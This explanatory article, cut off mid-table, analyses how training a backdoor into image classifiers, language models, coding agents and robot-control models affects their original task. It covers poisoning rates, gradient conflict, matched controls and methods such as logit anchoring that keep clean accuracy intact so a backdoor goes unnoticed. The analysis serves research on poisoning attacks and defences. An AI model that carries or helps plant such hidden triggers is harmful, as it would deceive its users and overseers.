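# How backdoor training interferes with a model's original task, and how the interference is measured

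## What does backdoor training do to a model?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a machine-learning model so that it appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model should still do its original task, such as recognising road signs or continuing English text. The same weights produce both behaviours, and training the backdoor can damage the model's original task. Interference is this damage, which can be a lower score on the original task or slower learning of it.

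In *BadNets*, an early example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) backdoored a network that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The trigger was a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, on the sign. On signs without the square, the backdoored network averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor. When the square was on a stop sign, the network classified the sign as a speed limit 90.3% of the time. It made the same mistake on a photograph of a stop sign with a real Post-it note stuck to it.

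Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, backdoored language models with a trigger phrase. Some of the models write gibberish after the phrase, and others switch from English to German. Without the phrase, both kinds write as usual.

### The parts of a network that training changes

A network's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and most of them are weights. A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation for that input. For a whole layer $i$:

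$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations, $w$ for the weights, $b$ for the biases and $\phi$ for the fixed function. A common choice of $\phi$, the ReLU, turns every negative sum into zero, so a neuron can output zero on most inputs and be active on a few.

The loss measures how far the model's outputs on the training examples are from the outputs the trainer wants. For each parameter, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then computes a new gradient and repeats. This procedure does not protect the parameters that the model already uses for its original task.

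### The joint objective

Backdoor training adds a second term to the loss. With $\theta$ for all the parameters together:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta)$$

Backdoor training can minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$, as in *SpikeTimer* (2026), a paper on using backdoors for copyright protection. The original-task loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}$ is lower when the model answers correctly on inputs without the trigger. The backdoor loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ is lower when the model gives the attacker's chosen output on inputs with the trigger. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the backdoor counts relative to the original task. Gradient descent moves the parameters against $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}} + \lambda\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$, so the update to a parameter that affects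 both losses is a compromise between them.

Often nobody chooses $\lambda$ explicitly, because the attacker slips altered examples into a dataset and the victim trains on it normally. The share of poisoned examples, $\rho$, then determines the weight. The average loss is $(1-\rho)$ times the clean average plus $\rho$ times the poisoned average, which is equivalent to setting $\lambda = \rho/(1-\rho)$. At 1% poisoning, $\lambda$ is about 0.01, and at 50% it is 1.

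*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) treats backdoor training as multitask learning, in which one model learns several tasks at once. A conventional multitask model has a shared base and a separate output layer for each task, but a backdoored model has one output layer for both the original task and the backdoor task. Only the trigger determines which task the model performs. In one of the paper's experiments, an image classifier with 1,000 object categories labels any picture that contains a small pixel pattern as "hen", so the backdoor has to use a label that the original task already uses.

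Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the two tasks conflicting because the original task and the backdoor assign different labels to the same triggered input. How often this conflict occurs in practice depends on the trigger. If a pixel pattern never occurs in ordinary photographs, the two loss terms never apply to the same input, and a large enough network could in principle satisfy both. A trigger made of ordinary words, however, can appear in ordinary inputs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained a film-review classifier to label every review that mentions the director Ed Wood as positive. Real reviewers do mention him, often as a byword for bad films, and the two loss terms require opposite labels for negative reviews that contain his name. Test accuracy still fell only from 91.4% to 91.3%, since few test reviews mention him.

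This kind of contradiction affects only inputs that contain the trigger. Interference in the strict sense is a change in how the model handles inputs without the trigger, and it can happen only through parameters that both tasks depend on.

### Why attackers want clean performance intact, and may not get it

Clean performance is the model's score on the original task, measured without the trigger. An attacker protects it so that the user will accept the model, since a backdoor never fires in a model that isn't used. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, a user pays someone else to train a network, tests it on held-out examples, and rejects it if accuracy falls below a target. Formal definitions therefore cover both clean performance and the backdoor. The definition in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) requires the correct label on benign inputs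 and the attacker's label on triggered ones.

A successful attack meets that requirement, but training may not produce one. The attacker may have no access to the user's held-back examples. Training also lowers the sum of the two terms, which can fall while the original-task term rises a little. The effect on the original task depends heavily on how the terms are weighted. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warn that with badly set weights the model fails to learn one of the two tasks. They gave a network that reads two-digit numbers two backdoors, one that adds the digits and one that multiplies them. With equal fixed weights on the three losses, accuracy on the original task was 94.48%, against 95.76% for a network without backdoors. When an algorithm rebalanced the weights during training, accuracy was 96.04%. That last figure is poor evidence that backdoors help, since a gap of 0.3 points could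 easily come from chance variation between training runs, but the comparison does show that the same backdoors can affect original-task accuracy differently depending on the weighting.

After backdoor training, the coding agents in *Kerkoporta* (2026) earned less reward on their ordinary tasks, while the language models in *Backdoor4Good* (2026) kept nearly the same benchmark scores.

### When the backdoor goes in, and what else is in the data

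An attacker can poison the training data from the start, so that the model learns its original task and the backdoor together, or can train the backdoor into a finished model (post-training injection). Interference can make a model trained on poisoned data learn its original task more slowly or less well, while post-training injection can degrade a skill the model already has.

*Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared both cases in reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards. It tested seven techniques that developers use to keep such agents able to learn, and found that the techniques changed backdoored agents much more when the backdoor was injected after training than when it was trained in from scratch. One technique, which caps the size of the weights, reduced performance on the original task by 20% on average in post-training injection. That figure measures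 the technique's effect on a backdoored agent, not the effect of the backdoor itself. The difference between the two cases is still a good reason not to apply results from one to the other.

Another choice is whether to keep clean examples in the training data. With them, the objective still includes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}$, which penalizes changes that harm the original task. Without them, the model trains on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ alone, so a change can ruin the original task without raising the loss. *Selective Amnesia* (2022), a paper on removing backdoors, describes the general distinction between multitask learning, which solves its tasks jointly, and continual learning, which takes them one after another without access to the earlier data. Post-training injection can follow either pattern.

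Leaving out clean examples does not always do visible harm. Souly and colleagues trained three checkpoints of Pythia, an open language model, on ten batches made up entirely of poisoned documents. Without the trigger, the models continued in English as often as before. They did worse on near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong phrase that a model continues normally, but further clean training brought it back close to 100%. The test was mild, because ten batches is very little beside the 143,000 in Pythia's full training run, and most of each poisoned document was ordinary English, so the models were still partly training on their original task.

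### The three standard measurements

The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formulas. Here, $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input with correct label $y$, and $T(x)$ is the same input with the trigger added.

- Poisoning rate: $\rho = |\mathcal{I}_p|/N$, the number of poisoned training examples divided by the number of all training examples.
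- Clean performance, for a classifier: $\Pr[f(x) = y]$ on test inputs without the trigger. Other tasks use a reward or another score.
- Attack success rate: $\Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}}]$, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output.

A poisoning rate can mislead on its own because it leaves out how many poisoned examples the model saw, and the count can matter more. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor both a 600-million-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model, although they made up 0.0035% of the smaller model's training text and 0.00016% of the larger one's.

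An attack success rate should be compared with a baseline. The film-review classifier already called 53% of the triggered reviews positive before backdoor training, so its 98% afterward is a rise of 45 percentage points.

A small drop in average clean accuracy can also hide a larger drop on one type of input. In the traffic-sign network with the yellow-square backdoor, the average fell by 0.7 percentage points, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose.

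Abbasi and colleagues define the change in clean performance as the score after the attack minus the score before it. For post-training injection, that difference combines the effect of the backdoor with the effect of further training, which shifts a model somewhat even without a backdoor. Researchers can separate the two by comparing the backdoored model with a matched control, a copy of the model that gets the same training without the backdoor. Souly and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for fine-tuning and found that models trained with and without poisoned data scored about the same on standard tests.

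A small test can miss a real loss of accuracy. *BadEngram* (2026) reports a test of a clean and a backdoored language model, each with and without the trigger, on 100 factual questions. Without the trigger, the clean model scored 87% and the backdoored one 84%, a gap the paper attributes to sampling noise. That is reasonable, since the standard error of the difference is about five points if the two scores are treated as independent. But it also means the test was too small to detect a real loss of three points.

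### Carrying, needed and suppressed neurons

None of these scores shows where in the network a loss comes from. To find the source, researchers look at individual neurons, and three descriptions of them are easy to confuse.

Suppose a neuron in the traffic-sign network responds to eight-sided outlines, and the network relies on it to recognise stop signs. Another neuron responds to the yellow square and pushes the output towards "speed limit", so it carries the backdoor. Backdoor training might shrink the weights feeding the outline neuron until it hardly responds, or shrink the weights connecting it to later layers. Either change suppresses a neuron that the original task needs, so the neuron contributes less to that task than before, even though it may play no part in the backdoor.

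| Neuron | What is true of it | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the backdoor | The triggered behaviour runs through it | Removing it lowers the attack success rate |
| Needed by the original task | Correct answers without the trigger depend on it | Removing it lowers clean performance |
| Needed, but suppressed | It contributes less to the original task than it would have without the backdoor | Comparison with a matched control; restoring its contribution raises clean performance |

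The descriptions can overlap, because one neuron may serve both tasks.

Most published diagnostics look for neurons that carry the backdoor, so that a defender can disable them. Gu and colleagues took the difference between average activations on clean and triggered images, and found groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) ranked neurons by their average activation on clean inputs and deleted them in order, starting with the least active. The effects fell roughly into three phases. At first nothing changed, because neither clean nor triggered inputs activated these neurons. Next the backdoor weakened while clean accuracy held. Then clean accuracy began to drop.

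Both procedures can miss a suppressed neuron. If it is barely active on both clean and triggered images, the difference between its two averages is almost zero. Pruning would remove it among the first neurons, with little further harm, because the network has already lost most of its contribution. A neuron that never learned anything useful would look the same, so telling the two apart requires the model as it was before the backdoor, or a matched control.

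## How much original-task performance is lost?

Backdoored image classifiers usually score within one percentage point of clean ones on their original task. Two coding agents lost five to seven points, and classifiers that researchers retrained on a few examples lost up to 15 points. The larger figures come from comparisons with the untouched model, not with a matched control.

### Image and speech classifiers

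Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers and 60 clean ones for *SoK*, a systematic evaluation of backdoor triggers. They used four networks (AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG and ResNet) and three datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10) and photographs in 200 categories (TinyImageNet). Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 2%. For each pairing of network and dataset, they compared the backdoored models' average clean accuracy with that of clean models trained the same way.

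At the 2% poisoning rate, accuracy fell by less than one point in ten of the twelve pairings and rose by 0.2 points for VGG on MNIST. It fell by about two points for ResNet on TinyImageNet, from 83.96% without poisoned data to 81.90%. About half of that drop had already occurred at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, where accuracy was 82.90%. In most pairings, the drop grew with the poisoning rate.

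The design of the study probably affected these figures. Abad and colleagues started from pretrained networks and, except in AlexNet, trained only the last layer and the normalization layers. Frozen layers keep what they have learned, so a fully trainable network might lose more accuracy. The averages also include triggers that barely worked. On TinyImageNet, a small square in the corner of the image mostly had an attack success rate near zero. If a network doesn't detect the square, the poisoned images are effectively ordinary photographs with wrong labels. These can lower accuracy by themselves, and may account for some of ResNet's two-point loss.

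The AlexNet results show why a backdoored model needs to be compared with a clean model trained in the same setup. With its early layers frozen, AlexNet scored about 46% on TinyImageNet, but the backdoor didn't work. When the researchers unfroze more layers, the backdoored versions scored about 21%. A clean AlexNet with the same layers unfrozen scored 21.73%, so unfreezing the layers caused nearly all of the 25-point drop.

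In *Can You Hear It?*, an earlier study of speech recognition, Koffas, Conti and colleagues (2021) found small changes in accuracy in both directions. They trained networks to recognise single spoken words, with a tone too high for people to hear as the trigger. With ten words to tell apart, the largest of their three networks averaged 95.71% accuracy without the backdoor and 95.85% with 80 poisoned examples. With thirty words, its accuracy fell from 95.14% to 93.52%. The smallest network instead lost about half a percentage point with ten words and gained 0.3 points with thirty.

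Koffas and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples may act as regularization, a mild disturbance that keeps a network from memorizing its training data. They also say the differences are small and need further testing. The variation across their 15 runs of each experiment supports that caution. The clean scores that averaged 95.71% had a spread of 0.42 points. If that is a standard deviation, the average is uncertain by about 0.11 points, nearly as much as the 0.14-point gain. The 1.6-point fall on thirty words is no more certain, because the backdoored scores there had a spread of 3.6 points.

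### Post-training injection with little data

Losses were much larger when researchers used very few training examples to add a backdoor to an already trained classifier. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) did this in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency* for three image tasks and two tasks that involved sorting film reviews into positive and negative.

| Task | Examples available | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
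|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 categories) | 640 | 94.72% | 93.58% |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 categories) | 640 | 78.79% | 75.90% |
| Tiny-ImageNet (images, 200 categories) | 640 | 66.27% | 53.39% |
| SST-2 (sentences from reviews) | 64 | 92.32% | 87.61% |
| IMDB (reviews) | 64 | 93.59% | 78.91% |

With the full CIFAR-10 training set, the same kind of injection left accuracy at 94.79%, slightly higher than before. This suggests that scarce data caused most of the loss on CIFAR-10, and probably on the other tasks. But the table has no matched controls, such as a model fine-tuned on 64 clean reviews. That model might also have got worse, because a large network can fit 64 examples in ways that don't generalize.

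On Tiny-ImageNet, the network kept more of its skill than the 13-point fall suggests, because it still ranked the correct label near the top for many of the images it now got wrong. The share of images with the correct label among its five highest-scoring guesses fell only from 85.30% to 81.11%.

Zhang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect small changes when the attacker has plenty of clean data. A finished model sits near a minimum of its clean loss, where the gradient is close to zero, so a small step in any direction barely changes that loss. Let $\eta$ be the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. For small $\eta$, training shifts the weights by approximately

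$$\delta \approx -\eta H^{-1} g^*$$

where $g^*$ is the gradient of the backdoor loss at the original weights, and the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the clean loss curves around them. Near a minimum, a shift $\delta$ raises the clean loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, which here equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, g^{*\top} H^{-1} g^*$$

Halving the poisoning ratio should therefore cut the rise in clean loss to about a quarter. The approximation holds only for small shifts, and it applies only to the loss on the clean training examples. When those examples are 64 reviews, a low loss on them guarantees little about other reviews. The approximation also doesn't describe the ResNet result on TinyImageNet, where the drop grew more slowly than the poisoning rate. Those networks were learning a new task and the backdoor together, so they didn't start at a minimum.

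### Language models

*Backdoor4Good* studied useful backdoors, such as one that makes a model refuse harmful requests when a marker appears in its standing instructions. The paper fine-tuned four open language models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on four such tasks. Each training set held 200 examples with the trigger and 200 without. The paper then tested the models on five benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods; MT-Bench, in which another language model grades the answers; and the language-understanding tests MNLI, RTE and SST-2. It describes the changes in performance as marginal.

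The scores only partly support that conclusion. All sixteen combinations of model and task scored 0.50 on RTE, which is what guessing would give because each question has two possible answers. Scores at chance level can hardly show whether performance was damaged.

On SST-2, Llama 3.1 stayed between 0.96 and 0.98, but Qwen2.5 scored 0.86 with the safety backdoor and 0.72 with one that controls access to medical answers. Both versions of Qwen2.5 started as the same model, so at least one must have scored seven or more points above or below the original. The backdoor may not be the cause, since one version was trained on harmful requests and the other on medical questions. *Backdoor4Good* compares its models with the originals, but not with copies fine-tuned on the same subjects without the trigger.

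*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) also reports little loss. It covers more than 1,000 evaluations of backdoors that slant a model's answers about a topic, some at much higher poisoning rates than usual. The backdoors largely preserved scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects.

Some of these losses may be small because researchers who propose attacks have a reason to adjust their training until clean accuracy holds, as it did at about 0.88 for the small question-answering models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026). Published losses are therefore probably smaller than those from careless backdoor training.

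### Coding agents

Short-answer tests can miss damage that builds up over a long task. A coding agent has to read files, run commands and correct its own mistakes over many steps. Robot-control models, which also act step by step, can fail completely at their original task after backdoor training.

*Kerkoporta* backdoored two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions. A short phase of reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for solving ordinary coding tasks. The paper measured clean reward on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. It reports each average with and without the runs that exceeded the time limit.

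| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite, all runs | Without timeouts | SWE-bench Verified, all runs | Without timeouts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0% | 42.8% | 42.9% | 51.8% | – |
| 4B, after fine-tuning | 24.1% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 49.7% | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 6 reinforcement steps | 27.4% | 42.6% | 39.6% | 50.7% | 95.5% |
| 4B, after 12 reinforcement steps | 35.6% | 58.4% | 40.9% | 51.1% | 96.2% |
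| 9B, original | 40.9% | 51.3% | 54.3% | 59.2% | – |
| 9B, after fine-tuning | 35.8% | 50.5% | 47.4% | 56.9% | 84.1% |
| 9B, after 12 reinforcement steps | 34.9% | 50.6% | 48.6% | 58.4% | 82.2% |
| 9B, after 22 reinforcement steps | 36.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% | 57.9% | 83.8% |

Fine-tuning lowered clean reward by 4.8 to 6.9 points across all runs. On SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of a difference between two models is about three points if the scores are independent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the 9B model's 6.9-point loss, but it is a more plausible explanation for the 4B model's 4.8-point loss.

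*Kerkoporta* reports that reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the loss while the backdoor stayed in place. The attack success rate changed by at most two points. The recovery was strongest in the 4B model, which ended 4.6 points above its original score on TerminalBench-Lite and regained 2.8 of the 4.8 points it had lost on SWE-bench Verified. Over all runs, however, the 9B model regained only 0.7 of the 5.1 points it had lost on TerminalBench-Lite and none of the 6.9 it had lost on SWE-bench Verified.

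The claim that the 9B model recovered depends on excluding timeouts, which fine-tuning had doubled on SWE-bench Verified, from 46 to 92. Excluding them helps separate slow runs from wrong answers, but each model's average then covers a different set of tasks. A user whose agent runs out of time also has no solution. The timeouts seem to have persisted, too. After 22 reinforcement steps, the 9B model averaged 47.3% over all runs and 57.9% without timeouts. If timed-out runs received no reward, they made up $1 - 47.3/57.9$, or about 18%, of the 500 tasks. That is roughly 92 timeouts again, and the number would be higher if some of those runs received a reward.

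### Backdoor or fine-tuning data?

The fine-tuning data could have caused this loss even without a backdoor. The example solutions in *Kerkoporta* came from a much larger model with 122 billion parameters. The paper suggests that imitating this model's long reasoning made the agents' runs longer, so more of them hit the time limit.

*Kerkoporta* also cites *Tmax* (2026), an open recipe for training terminal agents, in which small coding models lost about five points when fine-tuned on clean data. If clean fine-tuning caused the same loss in *Kerkoporta*, the backdoor would account for at most about two points of the total. This estimate is only suggestive, because the five-point figure comes from a different training run.

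*Kerkoporta* compares performance before and after poisoning and attributes any regression to the attack. This is fair if "the attack" means the whole training procedure, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the backdoor. A matched control, fine-tuned on the same large model's solutions without the poisoned examples, could have isolated it, but the paper reports none. The paper also gives clean reward at only one poisoning rate, so readers can't check whether more poisoned data meant a larger loss.

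The recovery has the same problem, because the original models received no reinforcement learning, which can improve a coding agent whether or not it has a backdoor. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning might have raised a clean 4B model's score on TerminalBench-Lite well above 35.6%. The backdoored model's higher final score therefore doesn't show that the interference was gone.

*When the World Lies* (2026) compares backdoored world models with matched clean controls. A world model is a learned simulator in which a second network, the actor, practises a task. Both the backdoored and the clean model were given the same further training on clean data. At the lowest learning rate (the size of each training step) and with the full data, the actor's clean score was 952.1 with the backdoored model and 957.1 with the clean one, a difference of about 0.5%. The gap was measured after this further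 training, so it could have been larger just after the backdoor was inserted.

At a learning rate thirty times higher, the clean control scored only 155.7, while the poisoned model scored 647.8. With a single actor for each setting, that gap is weak evidence that the backdoor protected anything, but the control's low score does show how much damage ordinary fine-tuning can do. Without a control, the backdoor would have looked like the cause of a similar drop in a poisoned model.

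### Equal accuracy, different answers

Even an accurate comparison of averages can miss interference. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 photographs correctly both before and after backdoor training. If the ten it gets wrong afterward are all ones it used to get right, its answers have changed on 20 photographs. A user who relied on it for the ten it now gets wrong would notice the change, although its average is still 90%.

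If the models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, with $e_1 + e_2 \le 1$, the share of inputs on which exactly one of them is correct can be anything from $|e_1 - e_2|$ to $e_1 + e_2$. Their accuracies determine the two error rates but not how often both models are wrong on the same input.

Zhang and colleagues use "global consistency" for agreement between the original and backdoored models in overall accuracy, and "instance-wise consistency" for agreement on individual inputs. One way they measure instance-wise consistency is to correlate the two models' correctness across test inputs. The correlation is 1 when both models are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs. When they injected a backdoor into a CIFAR-10 classifier using the full training set, accuracy went from 94.72% to 94.79%, but the correlation was only 0.739.

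The correlation makes it possible to estimate how many answers changed. If each answer counts as simply right or wrong, the share of inputs that both models get wrong is

$$e_1 e_2 + r\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

where $r$ is the correlation. With these error rates, that comes to about 3.9% of the test images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the original model failed on 528, the backdoored model on 521, and both on about 395. The backdoored model thus got about 126 images wrong that the original had got right, and about 133 right that the original had got wrong. Accuracy registers a net gain of seven images, while about 260 answers changed between right and wrong.

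Some of the 260 changes may come from the further training alone. Zhang and colleagues also trained a backdoored model from new random weights. Its accuracy was 94.74%, but its correlation with the original model fell to 0.547, which corresponds to about 450 changed answers. A clean model trained from new random weights would also disagree with the original on some images. Measuring instance-wise consistency therefore requires a matched control, just as measuring average accuracy does.

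Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce these changes by adding a penalty to the training loss, which they call logit anchoring. Logits are the scores that a classifier gives to each category before it converts them into probabilities. For a clean input $x$, the penalty is

$$\sum_i \left(s_i(\theta+\delta, x) - s_i(\theta, x)\right)^2$$

where $s_i$ is the logit for category $i$, $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\delta$ for the change in them. Training then has to keep each clean score close to its original value as well as getting the label right.

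In the experiment with 640 CIFAR-10 images, anchoring raised the correlation from 0.697 to 0.859 and clean accuracy from 93.58% to 94.41%. The estimated share of answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right fell from about 3.4% to 1.5%. The attack success rate was almost the same, at 97.63% without anchoring and 97.28% with it, so the backdoor did not need most of the changes that ordinary backdoor training had made to clean answers.

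## Do the two tasks pull the weights in opposite directions?

Researchers who compare the gradients of the two tasks during backdoor training usually find that the gradients partly oppose each other. This opposition can slow learning of the original task, the backdoor or both, depending on how heavily training weights each one. This opposition does not explain the worst reported results, in which robot-control models failed at both tasks.

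### The effect of one training step

Suppose a training step follows only the backdoor gradient $g_{\text{bd}}$, with learning rate $\alpha$. Let $g_{\text{orig}}$ be the clean gradient, meaning the gradient of the original-task loss. If the step is small, the original-task loss after it is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}(\theta - \alpha g_{\text{bd}}) \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}(\theta) - \alpha\, g_{\text{orig}} \cdot g_{\text{bd}}$$

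The last term contains the inner product of the two gradients, which multiplies their matching components and adds the results. The backdoor step also lowers the original-task loss if the inner product is positive, but raises it if the inner product is negative, in which case the two gradients conflict.

Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(g_{\text{orig}}, g_{\text{bd}}) = \frac{g_{\text{orig}} \cdot g_{\text{bd}}}{\|g_{\text{orig}}\|\,\|g_{\text{bd}}\|}$$

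The cosine of the angle between the two tasks' gradients is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A negative cosine therefore means conflict, but the change in the loss also depends on the gradients' lengths, which the cosine leaves out.

Take a model with two parameters, a clean gradient of $(1, 0)$ and a backdoor gradient of $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Both gradients have length 1, so their cosine equals their inner product, −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the losses change as follows:

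| The step follows | Change in original-task loss | Change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|
| The backdoor gradient only | +0.06 | −0.10 |
| The clean gradient only | −0.10 | +0.06 |
| The sum of both | −0.04 | −0.04 |

A training step on the backdoor alone damages the original task, which is the risk in post-training injection without clean examples. A joint step still improves the original task, but by 0.04 instead of the 0.10 that clean training would give. Conflict in joint training can therefore slow learning without removing ability, and the model may catch up if training goes on long enough.

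The sum in this example gives both tasks equal weight, as a poisoning rate of 50% would. At 1% poisoning, the backdoor gradient counts only about a hundredth as much as the original-task gradient. With the cosine still at −0.6, the original-task loss then falls by 0.0994, almost as much as in clean training, while the backdoor loss rises by 0.059. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that no fixed weighting of conflicting losses gives the best model, so their algorithm adjusted the weighting during training.

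### Measurements on robot-control models

The strongest reported conflict is in vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. In *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind, on simulated household tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. They kept the original weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter. While training with an adapted version of BadVLA, an earlier attack, they tracked the cosine over the adapter's parameters. It fell early and settled near −0.4 after about 400 steps, moving between −0.2 and −0.5.

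The models trained with earlier attacks did very badly on their original task. These are the results on LIBERO-Spatial, a group of tasks that test spatial reasoning, with 5% of the training data poisoned:

| Training | Clean success | Attack success | Final training loss | Error in predicted movements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 91.5% | – | 0.12 | 0.028 |
| BadNet | 4.5% | 0.8% | 1.68 | 0.412 |
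| BadVLA, adapted | 17.5% | 13.1% | 1.42 | 0.385 |
| Attack designed to avoid conflict | 88.8% | 83.5% | 0.15 | 0.034 |

A third earlier attack scored 13.6% on clean tasks and 10.1% on attack success. In the failed runs, some robots hardly moved and others jittered. Chen and colleagues blame gradient conflict for these failures, and the cosine for their own attack stayed near zero. The models were learning the LIBERO tasks and the backdoor together, so the low clean scores probably reflect a failure to learn the tasks rather than the loss of a skill they already had.

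*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a much weaker conflict. It also used LIBERO-Spatial, and tested OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA that predicts several movements at once. Five of the 500 training demonstrations were poisoned. When clean and poisoned data updated the same adapter, the cosine was negative in 68.14% of measurements, but its mean was only −0.103.

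If the cosines followed a normal distribution, these two numbers would give a standard deviation of about 0.22, and only about 9% of the cosines would be below −0.4. The typical value in the experiment by Chen and colleagues would then be unusual in this one.

Clean performance fell much less, too. Huang and colleagues tested two earlier attacks on the original OpenVLA, using the same LIBERO-Spatial tasks but 1% poisoning. Clean success was 79.6% and 77.4%, compared with 84.7% for a clean model. The 84.7% figure comes from published evaluations whose procedures may differ, so the gaps of five to seven points are approximate.

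The losses were larger for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO's long tasks, where clean success fell from 94.5% without a backdoor to 58.2% with one attack and 74.2% with the other. Small errors can build up over a long task, so weak interference might have a large effect there. Huang and colleagues measured the cosines only on LIBERO-Spatial, so they couldn't tell whether conflict was stronger on the long tasks.

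### Why the two cosines may differ

The experiments differ in their poisoning rates, models and attacks, and the attacker's goal may also matter. On LIBERO-Spatial, Huang and colleagues used a cup as the trigger and trained the robot to put the cup on the plate. In the original tasks, the robot puts a bowl there. Most of the movement is useful for both tasks, so their gradients could point partly in the same direction.

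Differences in how the researchers measured the cosine could also account for part of the gap. One is the choice of layers. A cosine over many layers gives most weight to the layers with the largest gradients. Suppose both gradients have length 3 in one layer, where their cosine is 0.1, and length 1 in another, where it is −0.8. The cosine over both layers is

$$\frac{3 \cdot 3 \cdot 0.1 + 1 \cdot 1 \cdot (-0.8)}{\sqrt{10}\,\sqrt{10}} = 0.01$$

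The overall figure shows no conflict, even though one layer has a lot. Conflict can also vary between layers in real networks. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, measured each layer's cosine in a language model with adapters. The cosine was lower in higher layers when the adapters came after the model's own layers, but varied much less across layers when the adapters ran in parallel with the model's own layers.

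The stage of training matters because the cosine changes as the model learns. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it took about 400 steps to settle. Huang and colleagues started their own method from a checkpoint already trained on clean demonstrations. If the model in their cosine measurements also started from that checkpoint, it had less left to learn about the original task, and its clean gradient was probably smaller and noisier.

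Batch size affects that noise. A batch is the set of examples from which training computes one gradient, and a small batch gives only a rough estimate of the gradient over all the data. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, they don't change the average inner product, but they do make both vectors longer, which moves the cosine towards zero. If the noise in each estimate is unrelated to the true gradient and has the same average length, the cosine shrinks to about half its true value.

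Poisoned examples are also scarce in ordinary batches. Chen and colleagues used batches of 32 with 5% poisoning, so a batch held 1.6 poisoned examples on average. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the earlier attacks on OpenVLA-OFT used batches of eight. At 1% poisoning, about 92% of such batches would hold no poisoned examples. Measuring the backdoor gradient reliably therefore requires collecting extra poisoned examples.

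Chen and colleagues state which parameters their cosine covers, but Huang and colleagues don't state the layers, training steps or batch size behind theirs. Neither group tested why such measurements might differ. The gap between −0.4 and −0.103 may therefore come from differences between the models, differences in how the groups measured the cosine, or both.

### Which task loses?

Chen and colleagues write that the clean gradients overwhelm the backdoor gradients, so the model doesn't learn the backdoor. They also blame the conflict between these gradients for the collapse in clean success. The first claim fits the arithmetic of a small training step, but the second is much harder to reconcile with it.

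When a step follows $g_{\text{orig}} + \lambda g_{\text{bd}}$, the two losses change by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}} = -\alpha\left(\|g_{\text{orig}}\|^2 + \lambda\, g_{\text{orig}} \cdot g_{\text{bd}}\right)$$

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}} = -\alpha\left(g_{\text{orig}} \cdot g_{\text{bd}} + \lambda\|g_{\text{bd}}\|^2\right)$$

Which loss rises depends on the cosine and on the ratio $r = \lambda\|g_{\text{bd}}\| / \|g_{\text{orig}}\|$, the length of the weighted backdoor gradient relative to the clean one. For a cosine of −0.4:

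| Ratio $r$ | Original-task loss | Backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Falls | Rises |
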